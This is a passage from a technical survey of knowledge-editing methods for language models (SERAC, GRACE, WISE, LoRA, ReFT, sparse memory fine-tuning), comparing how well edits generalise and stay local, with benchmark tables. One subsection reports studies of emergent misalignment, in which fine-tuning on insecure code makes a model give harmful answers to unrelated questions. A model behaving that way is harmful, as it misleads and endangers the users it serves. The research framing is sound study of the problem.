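The small model can handle some questions that a single replacement vector can't. For example, given the edit about Burnham and the question "Which country is Andy Burnham prime minister of?", it can work out that the answer is a country. An edit can also be an instruction, such as a topic and the attitude the model should take towards it. The method stores edits in a list, so their order matters only if two of them contradict each other.

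Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier on a dataset of edits z, each with examples inside and outside its scope, by minimising

−log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))

where g is the estimated probability. If the classifier gives 0.9 to a paraphrase and 0.2 to an unrelated question, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33.

The simpler version of SERAC's classifier turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability that the edit applies. The probability is at least 50% when the distance is at most about 0.83, so the patch applies inside a ball around the edit, as in GRACE. SERAC fixes the radius of this ball and trains the distances, whereas GRACE adjusts the radius and uses the model's existing distances.

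The version that needs more compute reads the edit and the question together, which helps when a small detail matters. A single vector may not distinguish a sentence about 105,000 coronavirus deaths from one about 111,000. In fact-checking, reading both texts together cut the share of out-of-scope answers that changed from 24.7% to 7.4% and made the edits more successful.

Most of SERAC's errors came from the gate. On question answering, Mitchell and colleagues measured the two parts separately:

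| Type of question | Classifier correct | Small model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| In scope, needs reasoning | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Out of scope, random | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Out of scope, similar to the edit | 96.7% | 4.2% |

The last column shows that the small model rarely answers unrelated questions correctly, so sending it one by mistake usually makes the answer wrong. In fact-checking, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the claims that resembled an edit but lay outside its scope.

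SERAC needs a suitable dataset of edits to train on. Hartvigsen and colleagues assumed that a developer wouldn't have one, and built a simplified version, Defer, that learns its gate and its replacement outputs from the incoming corrections alone. Defer ruined GPT-2 XL's predictions of ordinary web text, but that result is weak evidence of how SERAC would perform with the training data it was designed for.

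### Routing by the size of the change

WISE copies the value matrix V of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy, V′. If a(x) is the layer's list of activations for input x, the routing score is

Δ(x) = ‖a(x)(V′ − V)‖

which is the length of the difference between the two matrices' outputs. The layer uses V′ if the score exceeds a threshold ε, and V otherwise. The threshold is the lowest score that any edit has produced so far.

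The score measures the same overlap that causes collateral damage in fine-tuning. After one gradient step on the copy, it is proportional to the size of the dot product between the new input's activations and those of the corrected question. In the worked example, the scores equal the shares of the correction calculated earlier, so a threshold of 1 would exclude the paraphrase, which scores 0.94, but admit the input (3, 0), which scores 1.2. The gate removes only small side effects, so training has to keep the scores of unrelated inputs low.

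WISE does this by adding a margin loss to the usual loss for the desired answer. For an edit xₑ and an unrelated input xᵢ, the default settings give

max(0, Δ(xᵢ) − 5) + max(0, 20 − Δ(xₑ)) + max(0, 10 − Δ(xₑ) + Δ(xᵢ))

The three terms in WISE's loss push the unrelated input's score down to 5, push the edit's score up to 20, and keep the two at least 10 apart. If the edit scores 12 and the unrelated input scores 8, the loss is 3 + 8 + 6 = 17. The loss is zero once the scores reach 20 and 5, whereas Transformer-Patcher's exponential losses never reach zero. Like Transformer-Patcher, WISE needs a sample of unrelated inputs.

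In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, removing the margin loss reduced locality after 1,000 edits from 1.00 to 0.72, but raised reliability from 0.77 to 0.84 and generality from 0.72 to 0.79.

To limit interference between edits, WISE also divides them into groups, two by default. Each group trains its own copy of the matrix, and a random mask allows only 20% of that copy's entries to change. Two masks share about 4% of the matrix's entries. WISE then merges the copies by discarding the smallest changes, choosing a sign for each entry, and averaging only the changes with that sign. If one group changes a weight by +0.3 and the other by −0.1, the merged change is +0.3, whereas a plain average would be +0.1. In a test with 100 edits, this kind of merging gave a reliability of 0.85, against 0.63 for plain averaging.

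Some overlap between the masks seems to help. With five groups, reliability was 0.73 when the masks could overlap and 0.64 when they could not. *WISE* suggests that the shared entries act as anchors for the merge, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Another version keeps several edited matrices and uses the one with the highest score. This introduces a new kind of error, in which the gate opens for the right question but selects the wrong matrix. After 3,000 edits, it selected the correct matrix only about 60% of the time. Training each new matrix to keep a low score on earlier edits raised this to nearly 88%.

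### The trade-off in gate width

If a patch applies to every input within a set distance of an edit's key, increasing that distance can add paraphrases and unrelated inputs, but it can't exclude any input already covered. Changing the distance therefore can't both catch more paraphrases and exclude more unrelated inputs. Lowering WISE's threshold or SERAC's 50% cutoff involves the same tradeoff.

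Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this on a small T5 model, using some wordings of each question for editing and holding out the rest. With an initial radius of 0.1, GRACE preserved the model's original performance best, but it accumulated 547 entries over 1,000 inputs, and only 60% of the held-out wordings ever fell inside a ball. With larger radii, it needed fewer entries and covered more held-out wordings, but preserved less of the original performance and of the earlier edits.

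When a model is edited many times, a wide gate can also interfere with other edits. Yu and colleagues tried initial radii of 50, 75 and 100 on a small T5 model. Larger radii produced fewer clusters but more conflicts, which led to more forgotten edits.

These numbers don't carry over between setups. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 in their main test on a small T5, while Yu and colleagues settled on 75 for a small T5, 10 for a large one and 1 for GPT2-XL. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in medical tests of BalancEdit, where the best value of α differed greatly between two models. They attribute this to how tightly each model's hidden states cluster. When the hidden states lie in a very narrow cone, a slight change in the radius can add or remove many inputs.

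A developer can improve both generalisation and locality only by changing what the gate measures, so that paraphrases move closer to the edit or unrelated inputs move further away. SERAC's more compute-intensive classifier did this, and choosing a different layer can too. GRACE generalised well in the second and fourth blocks of T5 while preserving the original performance, but generalised worse in the blocks at either end of the range tested. In MELO, taking the keys from the first layer sharply reduced locality. WISE worked best in the middle-to-late layers of Llama-2-7B, and its locality fell as low as 0.096 when it was placed in the first or last layers.

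Even an accurate gate can do more harm than good if few questions concern the edits. SERAC's classifier accepted 98.5% of paraphrases and wrongly accepted 0.4% of random unrelated questions. If one question in 1,000 were a paraphrase of an edit, then out of a million questions the classifier would correctly accept 985 and wrongly accept about 4,000. A narrower gate would wrongly accept fewer questions but leave more paraphrases uncorrected.

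In some cases neither widening nor narrowing the gate is satisfactory. Zhu and colleagues used BalancEdit to teach a medical model to recognise a brain lesion, but the gate stayed shut for an image of the same patient with one more lesion. Another edit corrected a diagnosis of consolidation, a sign of disease in the lung, and the model then reported consolidation in a healthy scan taken from the same patient three months later. A wider gate might have opened for the image with the additional lesion, but it would also have made errors like the one on the healthy scan more likely.

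## Why a small adapter is not automatically local

Standard LoRA has no gate like the one in MELO, so the model uses the added weights to answer every question. LoRA can therefore cause the same kind of collateral damage as fine-tuning, and in some experiments it has caused more.

### What LoRA adds to a layer

If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA changes the output to

W₀x + sBAx

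*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) uses A for a matrix with r rows, B for a matrix with r columns, and s for a fixed scaling number. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. The rank, r, is usually small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

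The product BA is still a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and in general none of its entries is zero. A developer can add BA to W₀ after training and discard A and B. The resulting model has the same form as a fine-tuned one, with nearly every weight in W₀ changed.

The added term, BAx, is linear in x, so doubling the input doubles the change. It is zero only if A maps the input to zero or, in a special case, if the columns of B cancel. Suppose a rank-one adapter has A = (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first, and B is set so that the corrected question, (2, 1), gets exactly the needed correction.

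| Input to the layer | Ax | Share of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected question, (2, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| Paraphrase, (1.9, 0.9) | 1 | 100% |
| Unrelated question, (1, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| Unrelated question, (3, 0) | 3 | 300% |
| Unrelated question, (−1, 2) | −3 | −300% |

This adapter has no effect at (1, 1), where an ordinary gradient step applied 60% of the correction. But at (3, 0) it applies three times the correction meant for (2, 1), and at (−1, 2) it applies the same amount in the opposite direction.

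A small rank can even increase the overlap between inputs. Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the first gradient step changes only B. If u is the corrected input, another input x then receives this share of the correction:

(Ax · Au) / (Au · Au)

This is the earlier overlap formula, except that A first reduces both inputs to r numbers. Two inputs that are orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions usually don't stay orthogonal after a random reduction to 16. Their cosine is then typically about 0.25 in magnitude, so an orthogonal input of similar length would receive about a quarter of the correction, with either a positive or a negative sign. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer would give it none. This describes only the start of training, because later steps also train A.

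Developers also tend to put adapters in many layers, so even if one adapter has no effect on a given input, another can still change the model's output, as in fine-tuning.

### Why a linear change struggles to stay local

ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, is another adapter without a gate. It changes the hidden state h directly:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The rows of R specify a few directions, and A and b determine the new values along them. ReFT acts only at chosen positions in the text, such as the last three tokens of the question, but it acts there on every question, regardless of topic.

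Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, prove that a change of this form must trade generality against locality. They make two assumptions:

- The model gives the new answer if the hidden state reaches some target value t.
- Every hidden state has a "stable ball" around it, within which all states carry the same knowledge.

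Suppose h₀ is the hidden state for the corrected question, and the edit moves it a distance of 5 to t. For the edit to generalize, every state within 1 of h₀ must land within 1 of t. The map Φ therefore can't stretch distances, so the size of the shift, ‖Φ(h) − h‖, can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from h₀.

Now take an unrelated input whose ball has radius 0.5 and just touches the ball around h₀. It is 1.5 away from h₀, so ReFT shifts it by at least 5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2. That takes it well outside its own ball. In general, the theorem covers unrelated inputs whose balls touch the one around h₀ and have a radius smaller than

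ε₀ × (D − εₜ − ε₀) / (εₜ + 2ε₀)

where D is the distance from h₀ to t, and ε₀ and εₜ are the radii of their balls. With the numbers above, this limit is 1.

The argument doesn't depend on the adapter's rank, so using fewer directions wouldn't avoid the problem. The problem arises because the adapter is linear. A linear map that changes gently near h₀ must change equally gently everywhere, so it can't produce a gate's sharp cutoff.

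The theorem applies only when an unrelated input is very close to the edited one. In the example, the guaranteed shift falls to zero at a distance of 2.5. Outside the stable ball, the old answer is no longer guaranteed, but the model might still give it. The theorem also doesn't directly cover LoRA, because LoRA changes a matrix inside a layer instead of the hidden state itself.

### Training only the rarely used memory slots

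In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning with a method that trains only a few parameters specific to the new fact. They used models with 1.3 billion parameters. In their method, one of the model's 22 feed-forward layers was a memory layer. This layer works like the key-value lookup described earlier but is far more selective. It has a million slots, each with a key and a value, and each of its four "heads" retrieves only the 32 slots whose keys best match the current token.

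The model had this layer throughout its original training, so it had already learned to spread its knowledge over the slots. To teach it something new, Lin and colleagues freeze everything except the values in a small number of slots. They choose the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words common in one document but rare in others. The score of slot i is

(reads of slot i in this batch / all reads in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

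where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text and nᵢ is the number of those batches that read slot i. They used N = 1,000.

Suppose a slot accounts for 0.5% of the reads in the current batch. If only nine of the 1,000 ordinary batches read it, its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. If all 1,000 read it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. That slot probably helps with something general, such as grammar. For each batch, the method trains only the 500 slots with the highest scores, so it does not update this one.

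The model had to learn 1,000 facts one after another from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact. The researchers then measured F1 on NaturalQuestions, a different question-answering dataset.

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

All three learned the new facts about equally well, so LoRA's frozen weights and small size gave it only a modest advantage over full fine-tuning.

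Some of the difference could come from the experimental setup. The memory model had a different architecture and started with a higher score. Lin and colleagues also trained it with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. They report that the memory method still forgot less when all three used AdamW.

Tests within the memory model are better evidence about the mechanism. Training every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting without improving learning much, as did choosing slots by how often the batch read them and ignoring the web text. Fine-tuning all the memory model's weights was much worse. The selective lookup therefore wasn't enough by itself, and the choice of which slots to train also mattered.

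Because the keys and all the other weights stay frozen, an input that reads none of the changed slots produces exactly the same output as before. This guarantees locality for that input, as a shut gate does, but the guarantee covers fewer inputs as edits accumulate. With 500 slots per batch, 1,000 facts could change up to half of the million slots if no slot changed twice, and each token reads 128 slots. The small drop on NaturalQuestions suggests that most of these changes did little harm.

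### Adding memory to an existing model

Most models don't have memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general conversations. The model learned TriviaQA quickly with sparse training, while full fine-tuning taught it less and made it worse at GSM8K, a set of math problems. The best way to choose memory slots depended on the task.

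The same group then compared the approach with LoRA in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), training the model on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. They also tried keeping the original feed-forward layers and adding the memory alongside them. For the sparse versions in this table, they chose slots by how much more often the model read them on the batch than on ordinary text, instead of using TF-IDF.

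| Method | Gain on medical exam (percentage points) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory, added alongside | 2.5 | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, replacing layers | 1.0 | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 4.6 | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.4 | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The added memory caused almost no measurable forgetting, but the model gained only about half as much as with LoRA. It isn't clear how much LoRA would have forgotten if training had stopped at a gain of 2.5 points. The gain from the added memory depended on the selection rule and fell to 0.2 points with TF-IDF.

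Replacing layers caused more forgetting than LoRA on both measures, probably because it discarded weights the model needed. Local updates can't undo damage from installing the memory. Gupta and colleagues tested one small model on one subject, and didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of the earlier general training. Their results support Lin and colleagues' claim about forgetting, but not the claim that sparse updates reduce forgetting without reducing learning.

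### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is an unusually serious form of collateral damage. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. This kind of training tests whether a small adapter affects only the task it was trained on, although it isn't an edit in the sense used so far because it uses thousands of examples.

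Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked it eight open-ended questions, none about code, and had another language model judge the answers. After LoRA training at rank 32, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

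Within LoRA, smaller adapters did worse:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

These figures come from one training run per rank. The result for rank 32 is higher than in the main comparison, which gives some idea of how much runs can differ.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. They identified a direction in the hidden states that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The weight changes from LoRA training on insecure code lined up with this direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. When they removed the direction during LoRA training, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with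 5.1% when they removed a random direction.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models trained with LoRA. Training shifted the hidden states for unrelated questions in much the same directions as those for the training questions. The shifts tended to be more similar for questions whose hidden states had overlapped more with those for the training questions before training. This fits the overlap account of collateral damage, although the evidence is correlational.

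Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on openly harmful medical advice, about 22% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 13.9% with risky financial advice and 6.4% with advice on extreme sports. They also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code made another model, GPT-4o, broadly misaligned.

The rank effect may be specific to the 32B model. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low ranks in the 7B and 14B versions, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or below. They repeated the main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning over four training runs, but several other results come from a single run, and nearly all of them involve one model family.

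A low misalignment rate also doesn't make a change local. Full fine-tuning often made the model reply in code to questions unrelated to code, and LoRA did this more as its rank increased. These replies are less alarming than misaligned ones, but they are still collateral damage. The study shows that a small adapter can spread a harmful tendency further than full fine-tuning does, but not that full fine-tuning changes fewer answers overall.

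### Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

LoRA often preserves more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning does. In November 2026, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* compared the two methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite photographs, the fully fine-tuned model classified 97.2% of them correctly but kept 41.2% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. The model trained with LoRA classified 95.2% of the photographs correctly and kept 86.4% of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy.

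Language models can show the same pattern. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still had a higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, because it had learned the tasks better at first.

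These comparisons do not establish whether LoRA forgets less because its updates are low-rank or because it learns less. Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. In the CLIP study, full fine-tuning retained 55.0% after the satellite task at the lower learning rate and 3.7% at the higher one. A developer could therefore reduce forgetting by fine-tuning all the weights at a lower learning rate.

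Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, using a range of learning rates and saving checkpoints throughout training. When they compared each method only at the learning rate where it learned most, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had reported in 2024. Across the whole range, however, for every LoRA result on GPT-2 there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The overall pattern was the same on Llama-2-7B. This held when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the model's original training. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than lower ones.

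An appendix to Lin and colleagues' study allows a similar comparison for the 1,000 trivia facts, with both methods trained using plain gradient descent.

| Training run | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, lowest learning rates | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, moderate | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, moderate | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, stronger | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
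| Full fine-tuning, stronger | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The two methods did about the same damage when they learned only a little. When they learned more, LoRA preserved more of the answers to NaturalQuestions but did slightly worse on mathematics. Which method looks more local therefore depends on the test.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also found little difference in forgetting when LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about the same amount. On a medical question set, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 191 new answers and forgot 264 old ones with full fine-tuning, and learned 193 and forgot 286 with LoRA. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained models on official clinical guidelines, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

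LoRA may be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't have time to tune the learning rate, but that doesn't make it local. Even in the favourable CLIP result, the model trained with LoRA lost nearly 14% of its accuracy on images unrelated to the training task.

### Few parameters, frozen weights or conditional use

Conditional use explains a gated patch's locality better than its small number of parameters or its frozen original weights do. A small number of parameters can change every answer, as the rank-one adapter does. Freezing the original weights lets a developer recover the old model by removing the adapter, but it does not prevent unwanted changes while the adapter is active, as the patches trained without memory losses showed.

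Liu, Li and colleagues directly compared the size and locality of editing methods. The next table shows their results after a single ZsRE edit to Gemma 1.1 7B. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the matrices where it seems most useful. For WISE, they used a reduced version. BaFT, their own method, multiplies each of ReFT's directions by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the hidden state.

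| Method | Trained parameters | When it acts | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 4.8 million | On every input | 0.67 |
| ReFT | 0.3 million | On every input, at chosen tokens | 0.91 |
| BaFT | 0.5 million | More or less strongly, depending on the input | 0.94 |
| WISE | 9.4 million | Only if its gate opens | 1.00 |

All four had a reliability of at least 0.99. WISE trained twice as many parameters as AdaLoRA but preserved far more of the unrelated answers, with about the same generality (0.96 against 0.97). The gap was smaller in Llama 2 and Llama 3, where AdaLoRA's locality was 0.92 and 0.85. The methods differ in more than their gates, so the table can't isolate the effect of gating, but it does show that training fewer parameters doesn't always mean better locality.

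In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, sparse memory fine-tuning caused less forgetting than LoRA, even though it could change up to 44 million of the added memory's parameters over a whole run, compared with 9 million for LoRA. Size doesn't explain the differences among ungated adapters either. Li and colleagues compared six kinds with roughly equal numbers of parameters and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the original matrix, often caused more. Restoring those components to their original state after training reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones did.

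An adapter also has to be trained to act only on relevant inputs. Liu, Li and colleagues added BaFT's parts to ReFT one at a time and made 100 successive edits to Llama 2. ReFT alone had a locality of 0.84. Adding input-dependent weights raised it only to 0.86, because the training included no signal about which inputs to ignore. Adding a loss that kept the weights low on unrelated examples raised locality to 0.98, but reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

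## Results and costs over long runs of corrections

In three early comparisons of long editing runs, gated patches kept far more corrections than fine-tuning and usually did less damage to other answers. The comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and used models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small or old by current standards. They mostly tested simple forms of fine-tuning, which trained on one correction at a time.

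### Three early comparisons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues edited BART-base on ZsRE questions and a BERT model on fact-checking claims. Their short runs averaged about 139 corrections for BART-base and 63 for BERT. A longer run used every ZsRE question they had set aside for editing, on which the unedited model would have made 2,766 mistakes. SERA, in the table, is their variant of SERAC.

| Run | Method | Past edits kept | Paraphrases correct | Test accuracy kept |
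|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, about 139 edits | Fine-tuning, all weights | 43% | 68% | 91.0% |
| | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 39% | 68% | 92.5% |
| | SERA | 98% | 90% | 90.1% |
| | Transformer-Patcher | 99% | 82% | 99.6% |
| Claims, about 63 edits | Fine-tuning, all weights | 83% | 74% | 99.4% |
| | Transformer-Patcher | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Questions, thousands of edits | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 14% | 69% | 97.4% |
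| | SERA | 97% | 90% | 69.4% |
| | Transformer-Patcher | 97% | 81% | 94.8% |

Fine-tuning learned every correction at first, then lost more than half of them in the short question-answering runs. It affected other answers less. In fact-checking it kept 99.4% of the test accuracy, so the patches could do only slightly better.

In the longer run, fine-tuning with a KL penalty kept slightly more test accuracy than the patches, about 22.5% compared with 21.9%. The original model answered only 23.1% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning also did better on this measure than in the short runs, possibly because each correction is also an ordinary training example for the same task. But it kept only about 400 of its 2,821 corrections.

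The original model would have made 2,766 mistakes. The patched model needed 2,308 corrections, 458 fewer, so some patches must also have fixed later questions. SERA needed 3,558 corrections, which means it caused at least 792 new errors. SERA also lost far more test accuracy than fine-tuning did.

Hartvigsen and colleagues found a much larger gap in their 2022 test on GPT2-XL. They made 1,392 corrections to machine-written biographies, one sentence at a time, then measured perplexity (lower is better).

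| Method | Ordinary web text | Corrected sentences | Sentences already accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449 | 28.1 | 107.8 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 1,486 | 29.2 | 109.6 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of past edits | 2,394 | 35.3 | 195.8 |
| ROME | 30.3 | 103.8 | 14.0 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, while GRACE left it intact. Periodically retraining on all the earlier edits made the damage worse. This retraining includes no ordinary text, so nothing in it protects the model's other abilities.

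The gap between fine-tuning and GRACE was smaller in the study's other two tests. After 1,000 edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model, F1 on unrelated questions fell from 0.72 to 0.56 with fine-tuning and to 0.69 with GRACE. For a BERT model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, accuracy on the original test set fell from 99% to 52% with fine-tuning and to 81% with GRACE.

In the third comparison, *WISE* (2024) tested sequential ZsRE edits on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the scores after one edit and after 1,000. MEMIT-MASS is a version of MEMIT that edits in batches.

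| Method | Reliability, 1 edit | Generality, 1 edit | Locality, 1 edit | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generality, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| FT-EWC | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT-MASS | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

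The fine-tuning rows are weak evidence about long runs, because both methods already failed after one edit. The unedited model scored 0.36 on these questions, and FT-L raised the score only to 0.57. FT-EWC learned the correction but preserved just 2% of unrelated answers, which suggests the training was too aggressive from the start.

GRACE's generality of 0.08 is also unexpectedly low. When a paraphrase opens no gate, the model gives its original answer, so such misses alone should leave the score near 0.36, its value after one edit. The much lower score suggests that many paraphrases opened the gate for a different edit.

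### The "impossible triangle"

*WISE* calls these results an "impossible triangle" because earlier methods could not achieve reliability, generality and locality together over a long run of corrections. It attributes this failure to where each method stores its corrections. Methods that change the model's weights can generalize but damage other knowledge. GRACE, which looks up stored hidden states, protects other knowledge but misses paraphrases. The paper presents WISE, which edits a copy of one matrix, as a way to achieve all three.

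The triangle is a pattern in test results, and nobody has proved that it must hold. It doesn't appear after a single edit, when MEND scored 0.95, 0.93 and 0.98 on the three measures. MEMIT-MASS also fits it poorly, since it was mediocre on all three after 1,000 edits.

In these results, generality conflicts with locality, and reliability tends to decline as edits accumulate. This is a simpler description than a three-way conflict, which would also produce methods that are general and local but unreliable. None of the tested methods has this combination, and such a method seems unlikely because a model that fails on the exact wording of a correction will rarely succeed on a paraphrase.

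WISE only partly avoids the conflict. After 3,000 edits it still had perfect locality, but its average across reliability, generality and locality was 0.71, so the first two must have averaged about 0.57. The version that keeps several edited matrices averaged 0.73. When the researchers picked the right matrix for each question themselves, the average rose to 0.82, so many of the errors came from choosing the wrong matrix.

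### Longer runs and newer models

Comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to GRACE and WISE. Jung, Son and Lim (*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, September 2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the MQuAKE-Remastered dataset. They scored the edits with both teacher forcing and free generation, and ran general benchmarks including SQuADv2, which tests reading comprehension, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

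AlphaEdit calculates weight changes designed not to disturb existing knowledge. GLIME, Jung and colleagues' own method, is a restrained form of fine-tuning that mixes in past edits and general examples of good answers.

| Method | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, free generation | Generality, free generation | SQuADv2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 0.503 | 0.532 |
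| FT-L | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.171 |
| GRACE | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.503 | 0.532 |
| WISE | 0.479 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.209 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.654 | 0.481 |
| GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.596 | 0.486 |

GRACE left all five benchmark scores unchanged to three decimal places, but the model answered only 3.5% of the corrected questions as desired. A gate that almost never opens would produce this pattern. GRACE's radius needs tuning for each model, so the settings used may not have suited this one.

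WISE's scores barely changed on two multiple-choice tests (from 0.748 to 0.738 on Winogrande and from 0.802 to 0.778 on ARC) but fell much more on SQuADv2 and IFEval. Jung and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The gate may open too often on long prompts or during long answers, which a locality test made of short trivia questions would miss.

AlphaEdit and GLIME both change the model's weights, and both scored much higher than the two gated methods on reliability and generality, so freezing the original weights wasn't necessary for a good result here.

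The longest run is in *LadderEdit*, a study from October by Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026). They made 50,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using WikiBigEdit, a large benchmark, and included MELO and the gated editor from *MEMOIR* (2025).

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MELO | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MEMOIR | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
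| AlphaEdit | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| LadderEdit | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LadderEdit's lead is much less meaningful than it looks. It stores a separate LoRA patch for every edit, and the researchers matched each test question to the right patch themselves, while the other gated methods had to use their own gates. The result shows how well separate patches could work with perfect lookup, but not whether any gate could select the right one from 50,000 patches.

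The study does show how much keeping edits separate matters. After 500 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, using one LoRA patch per edit, again with perfect lookup, scored 0.85, 0.94 and 1.00 on the three measures. AdaLoRA, an ungated adapter, scored 0.01 or less on all three.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 benchmark scored freely generated answers from four medical image models after sequential edits. LoRA's reliability was between 0.58 and 0.98, but it preserved only 3% to 11% of the correct answers to other questions about the edited image. BalancEdit preserved 55% to 77% and GRACE 33% to 67%, but their reliability was lower, at 0.60 to 0.72 for BalancEdit and 0.33 to 0.54 for GRACE.

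The advantage of gating disappeared in a harder locality test. When an image contained several medical findings, GRACE preserved 1% to 15% of the correct answers about findings the edit didn't concern. BalancEdit preserved 14% to 47%, and ungated LoRA preserved 15% to 35%.

### Consequences that stay unrevised

A correction usually has consequences beyond paraphrases. If Burnham is prime minister, the answer to "In which city was the British prime minister born?" may also change. RippleEdits, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, sorts such consequences into types. *SUIT* (2025) reports how three methods that change weights performed on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The examples in the next table apply the benchmark's types to the Burnham edit.

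| Type of question | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is the prime minister of Great Britain? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Logical implication | What office does Andy Burnham hold? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
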